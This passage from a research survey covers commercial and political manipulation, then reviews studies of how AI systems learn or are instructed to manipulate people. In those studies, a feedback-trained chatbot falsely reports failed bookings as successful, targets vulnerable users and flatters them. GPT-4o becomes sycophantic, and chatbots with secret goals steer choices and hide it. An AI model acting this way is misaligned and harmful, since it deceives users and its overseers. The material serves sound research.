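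The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) reproduces one of the pages that interrupted customers on their way to the checkout. A large orange button offered "FREE Same-Day Delivery", and clicking it enrolled customers in Prime even if they never completed their order. To continue without joining, they had to click a link reading "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". Customers used orange buttons to move through other parts of the checkout, so they could easily have clicked this one without noticing what it did.

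Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, but cancelling, by the FTC's count, took six clicks across four pages with fifteen options. A customer first had to find the Prime account page and click "End Membership". This led to a page about the benefits they would lose, then to one offering other payment plans, and finally to one with five options, of which only the last cancelled the membership immediately. Amazon called this process Iliad internally, and according to a company document, its goal was to keep more of the members who tried to cancel.

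Some labels were also misleading. The button on the first of those pages sometimes read "Cancel My Benefits", although clicking it only opened the next page. A customer who clicked it and then closed the page could reasonably have believed the subscription was over. Amazon changed the wording to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, but waited until October 2022 to make the change in the United States.

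Vice, citing internal documents, reports that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad. The figure has no comparison group, so other changes at the company could have contributed. It also doesn't separate people who gave up on cancelling from people who took one of the cheaper plans, which they may have been glad to find.

The number of people who joined by accident is also disputed. Several employees testified that it was small, but an internal document said that customers "sign up without knowing they did", and many people said in Amazon's cancellation surveys that they had never meant to join. On 17 September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken a federal law on subscriptions by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the terms. Courthouse News reports that the judge did not decide whether cancelling was "simple", as the same law requires, because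 the evidence conflicted.

The trial opened the following week, and two days later Amazon settled. The FTC announced a civil penalty of $1 billion and refunds of $1.5 billion. It estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, though because of the settlement no court tested that figure. Amazon also had to add a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms prominently, and let people cancel by the same method they had used to join. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) notes that neither Amazon nor its executives admitted guilt, and quotes the company as saying that it works hard to make joining and cancelling simple.

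### Advertisements matched to personality

Advertisers can choose who sees their messages even on websites whose design they don't control. In 2017 Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski, Gideon Nave and David Stillwell published three experiments on Facebook that matched advertisements to people's personalities. They already had data linking personality scores to the pages people had "liked". Stillwell writes that a single Like is enough for a company to target customers effectively.

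In the largest experiment, a beauty retailer's advertisements reached about 3.1 million women. Some advertisements showed lively social scenes to suit extraverts, and others were quieter to suit introverts. The researchers sent each version to both groups. Women were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something when the advertisement matched their presumed personality.

The increase of about 50% was from a low base, since only 390 of the 3.1 million women, or about one in 8,000, bought anything. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, matching brought in roughly five extra buyers for every 100,000 women reached. Matching could still be profitable, since designing a second advertisement costs little.

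Even those five extra buyers are uncertain. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson (2018) pointed out that, within the audience an advertiser picks, Facebook's software looks for the people most likely to respond to each advertisement rather than choosing at random. The extraverts who saw the lively version may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one, for example in age or in how often they shopped online. The comparison would then mix the effect of the message with that of Facebook's selection. Randomly assigning individuals to the two versions would have prevented this. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's selection was very unlikely to produce the pattern they had found, in which each version did better with its own audience.

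It is also unclear whether matching exploits a bias. A woman who enjoys parties may respond to a party scene because it shows her a use for the product, and on reflection she might consider that a good reason to buy it.

Later work on political messages, which did assign people at random, found a more limited benefit. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) used survey data to predict which message would work best on which kind of person. For a US immigration bill, choosing messages this way was at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives they tried. For a universal basic income, it had no clear advantage, and using several personal characteristics worked no better than using one.

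### What investigators found about Cambridge Analytica

Much of the fear of psychological targeting comes from Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on American campaigns in 2016 and boasted of profiling voters' personalities. Investigators established a serious abuse of personal data. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz on Facebook that a few hundred thousand people took. Facebook then let such apps collect data on users' friends too, and later estimated that Kogan's app had gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan passed the data to the consultancy's parent company. The FTC concluded in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived quiz-takers by telling them that the app wouldn't collect their names or other identifying details.

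The evidence on persuasion is much weaker. The UK Information Commissioner, who seized the company's servers, reported in 2020 that the company had mostly applied well-known techniques with widely available software. The company's own staff had doubted the accuracy of its predictions, and it seemed to have exaggerated how much data it held. The Commissioner also found no significant involvement by the company in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early enquiries.

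None of the investigators measured whether the company's advertisements changed votes, and by then they had no way to. The claim that the company could steer elections came largely from its own sales pitch, and deserves the same suspicion as Bernays's account of the Easter parade. The company's opponents then repeated the claim as a warning, much as Packard had repeated the boasts of motivational researchers.

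### Trials of political advertising

Researchers can now randomise who hears from a campaign, which Lazarsfeld's team could not do in Erie County. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments, including nine new ones. Most of the 49 tested visits, phone calls or letters. Their best estimate of the campaigns' effect on which candidate people chose in an American general election was zero.

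Campaign contact did change some minds when it came months before the election, but the effect had faded by election day. Campaigns also persuaded people in primaries and ballot measure votes, where voters can't simply follow their party. This fits the view that political messages work best on people who don't yet know much about the choice.

In 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) showed 49 television advertisements to about 34,000 people online and questioned them soon afterwards. An advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and its average effect on voting intentions was under one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. The effects were similarly small for attacks and for praise, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents, which suggests that the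 small average does not hide large effects that cancel out.

Two much larger trials took place during the 2020 presidential election. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million campaign that showed voters in five closely fought states mostly anti-Trump advertisements on social media for eight months. Among about two million people, those assigned to see the advertisements were no more or less likely to vote than the rest. There was some evidence that the advertisements raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people likely to favour Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those likely to favour Trump, a difference that could matter in a very close state.

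Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) instead removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign. The trial covered about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. Most of the presidential advertisements went to each party's own supporters, and many were requests for donations, so they had little opportunity to change people's minds.

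### Why controlling the page has larger effects

Part of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Luguri and Strahilevitz recorded whether people accepted a service they had never heard of, on the same screen that pushed them towards it. The political trials measured opinions of famous candidates, or votes cast weeks later, while both parties were spending heavily. An interface that tried to make people vote for the other party would presumably also fail.

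A closer comparison is a study of search advertising at eBay, which owned StubHub at the time of the fee experiment. Thomas Blake and Steven Tadelis, who worked on that experiment, had earlier studied with Chris Nosko what happened when eBay stopped paying for search engine advertisements in some parts of the United States. They reported in 2015 that total sales hardly changed. The advertisements brought in new and infrequent customers, but most of the money was spent on reaching people who already knew eBay and would have bought anyway. Both experiments measured real purchases, and showing the fee later had far more effect than the advertising.

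The remaining gap makes sense because a message has to catch someone's attention, change what they think or want, and still influence them when they act. The design of a page can change the outcome without persuading anyone. People who join Prime by clicking what they take to be a delivery button have not changed their minds about Prime, and may not know that they have joined. Someone who gives up halfway through cancelling may still want to leave.

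Concealment and friction therefore explain much of the difference. Hidden prices and trick questions were among the strongest tactics in the data protection experiment, and many StubHub visitors left as soon as the fee appeared. These customers were mostly responding sensibly to the incomplete or misleading information on the page.

Bias still matters, because the friction is often too slight to explain the result by itself. Six clicks take a minute or two and save anyone who has stopped using Prime $139 a year. People who know this and keep putting it off show much the same inertia that keeps employees at a default pension rate. Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney measured this kind of inertia using payment card records for ten subscription services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the subscription stops unless the customer enters the new details, and far more people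 leave in those months than in others. The economists estimated that inattention raises the services' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, compared with what fully attentive customers would pay.

Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain ran an experiment with more than two million readers of a European newspaper, offering some a trial subscription that renewed automatically and others one that ended automatically. Between 24% and 36% fewer readers took the trial when it renewed automatically. Those who were deterred seem to have expected that they would forget to cancel. Readers can protect themselves by not signing up only if the page tells them about the renewal before they click.

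## How an AI system could learn to exploit biases: theory, simulation and training studies

StubHub tried showing a fee early or late in the purchase, and kept the late version because it sold more tickets. It didn't need to know why that version worked. Training can put an AI system through the same cycle of trial and selection thousands of times, so the system could end up using manipulative tactics that nobody chose.

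### Three routes to manipulation

The simplest way to make an AI system manipulative is for its operator to instruct it to manipulate people. A pharmacy could tell its chatbot to sell the $8 brand by playing on customers' fear of pain. Akbulut and colleagues and other researchers have tested manipulative chatbots on real people.

Training can also produce manipulation even if nobody asks for it or notices it. This can happen when a company rewards the system for something that manipulation helps to achieve, such as a sale, a high rating or, for a companion app, a long conversation.

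A system may also repeat persuasive patterns from the text it learned from. LLMs train on huge amounts of writing, including sales letters and campaign speeches. A model asked for an advertisement may write "only two left" because such phrases are common in advertisements.

LLMs copy human habits of choice from text. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People would prefer the larger amount even if they had no preference between the currencies, but the models still favoured Tenits in their own choices. In another experiment, the models read papers that described loss aversion as a bias, and they showed more loss aversion when the paper had reported more. But they were told to answer using only the paper, which makes the copying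 less surprising. These experiments also put the text in the prompt rather than the training data, and measured the models' own choices rather than their influence on people. They make it plausible that a model could pick up manipulative habits from text, but they don't show it happening.

Training text and reward probably work together, because reward can only strengthen answers that a model already gives now and then.

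### How reward can favour a misleading answer

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for a chatbot. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, rates them, and adjusts the model so that it is more likely to produce responses like the higher-rated ones. The rating can combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it.

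Suppose customers ask an online pharmacy's chatbot whether the $8 brand-name painkiller is stronger than the $3 own-label one. The chatbot honestly answers that the tablets are identical 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it replies that people with really bad headaches tend to trust the brand. Customers find the misleading answer more reassuring, so they give it a thumbs-up 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the honest answer.

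A simple form of training keeps the approved answers and has the model imitate them. In the first round, it keeps 54 honest answers (90 × 0.6) and 7 misleading ones (10 × 0.7) out of every 100, so the misleading share rises from 10% to 7/61, or 11.5%. Each round multiplies the odds of a misleading answer by 70/60. After 10 rounds the chatbot misleads 34% of customers, after 20 rounds 71%, and after 30 rounds 92%.

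The arithmetic would be the same if the reward were sales. It would also be the same whether the misleading answer created a false belief about the tablets or exploited a fondness for familiar names, because the reward depends only on whether the customer approved.

The outcome depends on the assumed approval rates. If customers rated the answer a week later, after comparing the two labels, training might favor honest answers. A checker who removed misleading answers before training could also reverse the trend, but would have to catch more than one in seven of them. The misleading answers that the checker missed would tend to be the subtle ones.

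### An adversary trained on a model of human choice

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed that a machine could learn to steer people without being told which weaknesses to use. Their systems played simple computer games and used no language. The researchers first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to push this network's choices towards a target. Finally, they tested the adversary on new human volunteers.

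| Task | What the adversary controlled | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | When each square paid a reward | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target square, against 50% with no preference |
| Press a key for one signal but not another | The order of the signals | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner | How much the partner repaid | 209 with a profit-seeking adversary, 155 with a fair one | The first earned more than a partner repaying at random, and the second narrowed the gap in earnings |

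In the first task, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. It assigned the target square's rewards to times when people were likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards to times when they probably wouldn't. Someone who then preferred the square that had rewarded them more often drew a sensible conclusion from a misleading sample. Much of the 70% therefore reflects the adversary's control over information rather than a flaw in how people used it.

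In the key-pressing task, the adversary exploited people's limited attention. Nine in ten signals required a key press, and the adversary put more of the exceptions towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. This caused about two extra errors in 350 trials.

In the investment game, people received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some to the partner. The experimenter tripled whatever they sent, and the partner decided how much to return. The profit-seeking adversary gained people's trust by repaying generously at first, then sharply cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round.

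Steering people's choices doesn't always require a learned model of how they choose. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) wrote their own algorithm for a similar two-option game, on the theory that people like regularity. It paid out in a regular pattern for as long as a player stuck to the target option. In a competition with 3,521 participants, it beat every other entry, with players choosing the target 69.8% of the time. Players who divided their choices fairly evenly found an average of 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest, so a strong preference did cost people money. But each reward was worth one cent, and people might look harder for better options if more were at stake.

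Dezfouli and colleagues also found that an adversary's success depends heavily on the model it trains against. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm instead of human data got the model of human choice to pick the target only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on that model succeeded 76% of the time against it and 70% of the time with real people. A tactic that works on a simulated user may work much less well on a person.

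### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations instead of games. The researchers used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other LLMs played the users, and no real people took part.

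In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even their most extreme views. When they considered trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

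Most people talking to a therapist would presumably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with only a small minority of susceptible users. An invented example shows how even a small minority can lead a chatbot to learn harmful behaviour. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 30% of the time. The other two approve of honest advice 40% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. A chatbot that is honest with everyone earns 79.2% approval, and one that encourages everyone earns 31.2%. One that can tell the two groups apart and encourages only the susceptible users earns 80.2%, so training still favours targeting them.

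When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in them and gave almost everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers had written hints about character into the users' backgrounds, such as that a person was gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. But the model still learned to target susceptible users when the backgrounds didn't call them gullible.

Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Having another LLM remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about errors and began talking people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic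 language often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the manipulative model scored about the same as the original.

The main weakness of this evidence is that Williams and colleagues decided what the simulated users would reward. The results show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a susceptible minority, but not how large that minority is among real users or how strongly its members would respond. The researchers themselves called the feedback in the setting about risky choices unrealistic. They did, however, find similar behaviour after training other models, the largest of which had about three times as many parameters.

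### Models competing for sales and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for real political candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who compared two messages at a time and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the winning messages. In one version, whose results are shown in the table, the models also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message. Another LLM judged which messages were misleading, and human reviewers checked its accuracy.

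| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained self | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. But most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and success and misleading claims didn't always increase together. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any extra sales, and Llama's posts became more popular and less misleading.

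The abstract makes the link between sales and deception look stronger than it was, because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that came from a different training method. The method with the larger sales gain, 6.3%, raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

El and Zou tested one result on real people, who compared product descriptions from the trained and untrained versions of Llama and preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This shows that training on simulated customers can produce text that appeals to real ones. False claims probably explain little of this preference. If 2.6% of the descriptions were misleading and people preferred every one of those, that would add only about 1.3 percentage points to the 50% expected by chance. Training may have made the other descriptions clearer or livelier.

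Developers are now building simulated audiences from records of real behaviour. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that uses 636 million recorded actions by 2.5 million people to predict how a user will respond to the next item on a platform. The model resembles the artificial player that Dezfouli and colleagues built, but on a far larger scale. A system trained against such a model would have a better chance of finding what holds real people's attention, whether or not they would approve of why it does.

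### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises earlier research that traced it partly to training on human ratings that favour agreeable answers. The pressure is the same as in the pharmacy example, except that it favours agreement rather than a reassuring hint.

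The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it added that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

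Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version, so the company released it. This case involved real users, unlike the study by Williams and colleagues, but it was an accident, not an experiment. Several changes happened at once, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

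Controlled experiments on how sycophancy affects people have since produced less alarming results than many researchers expected. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. But the conversations brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a right answer. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the convergence, but choices still ended up no further apart than without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the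 ordinary chatbot would drive people apart.

This is probably because the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. That may not hold for personal problems, where there are fewer facts to supply. The longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one. But they spent no less time with other people and were no more certain of their own views than the neutral group.

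Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity. People can reasonably enjoy a conversation because they feel understood, but that feeling gives them little reason to trust the advice. A reward based on users' choices would not distinguish between enjoyment and well-founded trust.

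People seem to want only so much flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated a strongly sycophantic chatbot higher for respect than an objective one (an average of 4.47 compared with 3.66), but the ordinary version did about as well as the sycophantic ones. A company that trains on approval therefore has a reason to keep some flattery, but not to increase it indefinitely.

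Knowing about sycophancy may not protect people from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of warning label with no label, and found that labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. An effect that persists after disclosure is more likely to involve a bias, although a short label gives people much less than full information.

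### Sellers and a buyer's AI agent

An AI agent that chooses products for a shopper can also have biases that others exploit. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a test in which the model Claude Sonnet 4 picked products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. Affonso simulated a market in which six sellers and a shopping platform learned by trial and error how to profit from a biased shopping agent. The shopper's gain, measured as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, fell by 37% when the platform and the sellers both learned, and by 27% when only the platform did. When only the sellers learned, it rose by about 10%, because the platform still ranked products by quality and the better sellers could afford more promotion. Most of the harm came from the agent's preference for products near the top of the list, because the platform could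 sell those positions to the highest bidder. The simulation involved no real shoppers, and its agent was a formula with preset biases rather than a working LLM, so the simulated gains and losses depend on those assumptions.

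## Experiments with chatbots that frame choices or pursue a hidden goal

Experiments with simulated customers can show what tactics an AI system might learn, but not whether those tactics would work on people. In the simplest experiments with real people, a chatbot poses one of the classic laboratory problems. More ambitious experiments give the chatbot a secret goal, such as selling a particular book, and let it work out how to achieve it.

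### Familiar biases in conversation

In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested whether people show status quo bias, the tendency to keep an existing arrangement, when a chatbot describes the choice. Their 1,100 participants, mostly in the United Kingdom, first chatted about an unrelated subject such as music. The chatbot then presented one of three decisions.

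Pilli and Nallur asked people how to divide a road safety budget between cars and highways. When the chatbot described an even split as the current budget, 14% of people chose to spend 60% on cars instead. When it described the 60% plan as the current budget, 51% chose it, and when it mentioned no current budget, 23% did. People also chose between teaching jobs at two colleges. Of those who would have had to move to the more prestigious college, 53% chose it, compared with 70% of those who already worked there. Pilli and Nallur found no effect in the third decision, which was about investing money.

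As with other defaults, these shifts reflect more than bias. People may have taken the existing budget as a recommendation, and staying at a college on the east coast avoids a move across the country.

Pilli and Nallur also tested framing with another 548 people and varied how tiring the earlier conversation was. In the easy version, the chatbot asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the hard version, it described performers whose fees and ratings depended on one another, asked which was best, and told people to remember the details of the last one.

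Framing effects are given here as Cohen's h, a standardised measure of the gap between two percentages, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In a version of the disease problem, the wording had a small, statistically unreliable effect after the easy conversation (0.21) and a large one after the hard conversation (0.73). A message about the environment influenced the choice between public transport and a car more after the hard conversation (0.57) than after the easy one (0.23), although the margins of error overlap. That message also gave people a reason to use public transport, so it did more than reword the choice. Stating the distance to a restaurant in minutes instead of miles made no reliable difference after either conversation.

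A seller might therefore gain something by tiring customers before making an offer. But the hard conversation did not noticeably strengthen status quo bias, and few real chatbots ask customers to solve arithmetic puzzles. The chatbot in these experiments also followed a script, so although the results show that some wording effects persist in conversation, they do not show that an LLM can find and exploit them by itself.

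### Summaries that change the tone of a review

An LLM can also change a frame without being asked to. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), 70 people read either product reviews or LLM summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original. The gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%, though the university describes it as making customers 32% more likely to buy.

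The researchers had picked summaries with extreme changes of tone, for example from negative to positive. Such changes are rare. In an earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Three changed the tone of about 15% of the reviews, and the fourth changed 34.5%. But each turned only about 1% to 2% from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably put buyers off. The 32-point gap therefore shows how much a badly distorted summary can matter, but it doesn't measure the average effect of summaries.

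A summary also leaves things out. One reviewer praised a tablet's apps, wallpaper, speed and weight, complained about its storage, and was sending it back. GPT-3.5-turbo cut the praise to half a sentence and kept most of the complaints, changing the tone from neutral to negative. A shopper who read only the summary would know less about the tablet than one who read the review, and could decide differently without any cognitive bias.

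### A helpful adviser and two manipulative ones

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot a hidden goal. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o and asked them to consider either purchases or emotional problems.

In the purchase scenarios, participants read what an imaginary shopper needed and could afford, then rated four unbranded products out of 10. When the product was a fitness tracker, one option suited the shopper. Another looked like a scam because it was unusually cheap, had few or no reviews and was available only by pre-order. A third had unnecessary features and cost too much, and the fourth had a low initial price but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. In one of the emotional scenarios, a quarrel with a close friend, the best option was to deal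 with the problem constructively, and the harmful ones were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

Participants then discussed the options with the chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. The neutral version was instructed to act in the user's interest. The second version had a secret target among the harmful options. Its instructions offered 100 points for steering the person to that target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third version had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

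Both manipulative chatbots had large effects. In the latest version of the paper, the odds that people rated the secret target above the best option for purchases were 5.2 times as high with the second chatbot as with the neutral one, and 8.0 times as high with the third. For emotional problems, the ratios were 5.5 and 5.7. Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the list of tactics helped overall. The size of the effect is clearer in an earlier version of the paper, where people in the emotional scenarios switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative chatbot and 13% with the neutral one.

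Part of this gap came from the neutral chatbot's good advice. In the emotional scenarios, it led people to switch to the best option in 28% of cases, compared with 12% or 13% for the manipulative versions. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much worse off the manipulated participants were than they would have been without one.

The result also doesn't show that psychological tactics are useless. The second chatbot had no list of tactics, but it had a description of the participant's personality and instructions to consider their vulnerabilities before replying. GPT-4o's training data presumably already included plenty about flattery and guilt. The list may also have made the third chatbot's hidden motive easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of its users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13% for the second chatbot and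 none for the neutral one.

### Google DeepMind's test in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues asked a similar question on a much larger scale, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About a third talked to Gemini 3 Pro after the researchers gave it a secret goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that had a secret goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The rest read a set of cards.

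The cards were also one-sided, so the experiment measured what a conversation adds to the effect of reading one-sided material, not the whole effect of hearing only one side.

In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between two invented funds, one safe and one risky. They could then stake a bonus of about $1 on their plan. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. In the policy studies, they gave their opinion of a national policy and could sign a petition or donate part of a $3 bonus to an invented non-profit.

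In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Another LLM checked the responses for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The model was still pursuing a secret goal when it had no instructions to manipulate, so the 8.8% doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot uses these tactics.

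| Subject | Conversation compared with cards | What the instruction to manipulate added |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more opinions and won more petition signatures, but not more donations | No reliable difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more investment plans and led more people to stake their bonus | Strengthened more existing preferences |
| Health | Neither version reliably changed what people did, and the one without the instruction strengthened fewer preferences than the cards | Won over more people who had preferred the other supplement |

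In the policy studies, the instruction more than tripled the rate of manipulative tactics but did not reliably change the outcome. Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired, since conversations containing them were less likely than others to change people's beliefs. Conversations that maligned other people or groups were more likely to change them. But the experiments didn't control when the model used each tactic, and it may have appealed to fear more often when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many such correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so a few could be due to chance.

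The conversations worked best on investments. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people could explore technical details with the model, which they couldn't do with the cards, so some of the effect may have come from information. In the health studies, people found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable than on the other subjects. The cards in those studies were presented as the views of a focus group, which may have made them unusually convincing.

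The results in India also differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to take action or give up money, although their existing opinions strengthened less.

### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment that was closer to real shopping. The researchers invited 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to keep from 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Their software secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Because the selection was random, sponsored books were also no worse than the others on average, unlike the harmful products in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues.

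One group used an ordinary search page. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column of the table shows the average score for detecting the promotion. Each person's score was the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
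|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade people added 34 percentage points. The five models were about equally persuasive. Only 22% of the people they tried to persuade said they had noticed any steering, although those who did usually named the right books.

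Chatbots were less effective at selling sponsored books when instructed to hide the attempt. They tailored their pitch to the customer less often and described the other books more fully. The share of people who bought a sponsored book was still 14 percentage points higher than with the neutral chatbot, and fewer people noticed the attempt.

Sales of sponsored books were 5.7 points lower with the labels, a difference that chance could produce. This is only weak evidence that labels don't work, because the margins of error allow for anything from a fall of about 12 points to a slight rise. Salvi and colleagues also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But even if the true fall was 12 points, the chatbot would still have been far more effective than the search page.

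The labelled group's detection score of 35.1% looks strange, since the labels showed which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with bias in the chatbot's advice. The survey question was whether the system had been biased or had steered them, and a customer could reasonably have answered no because the shop had disclosed the sponsorship.

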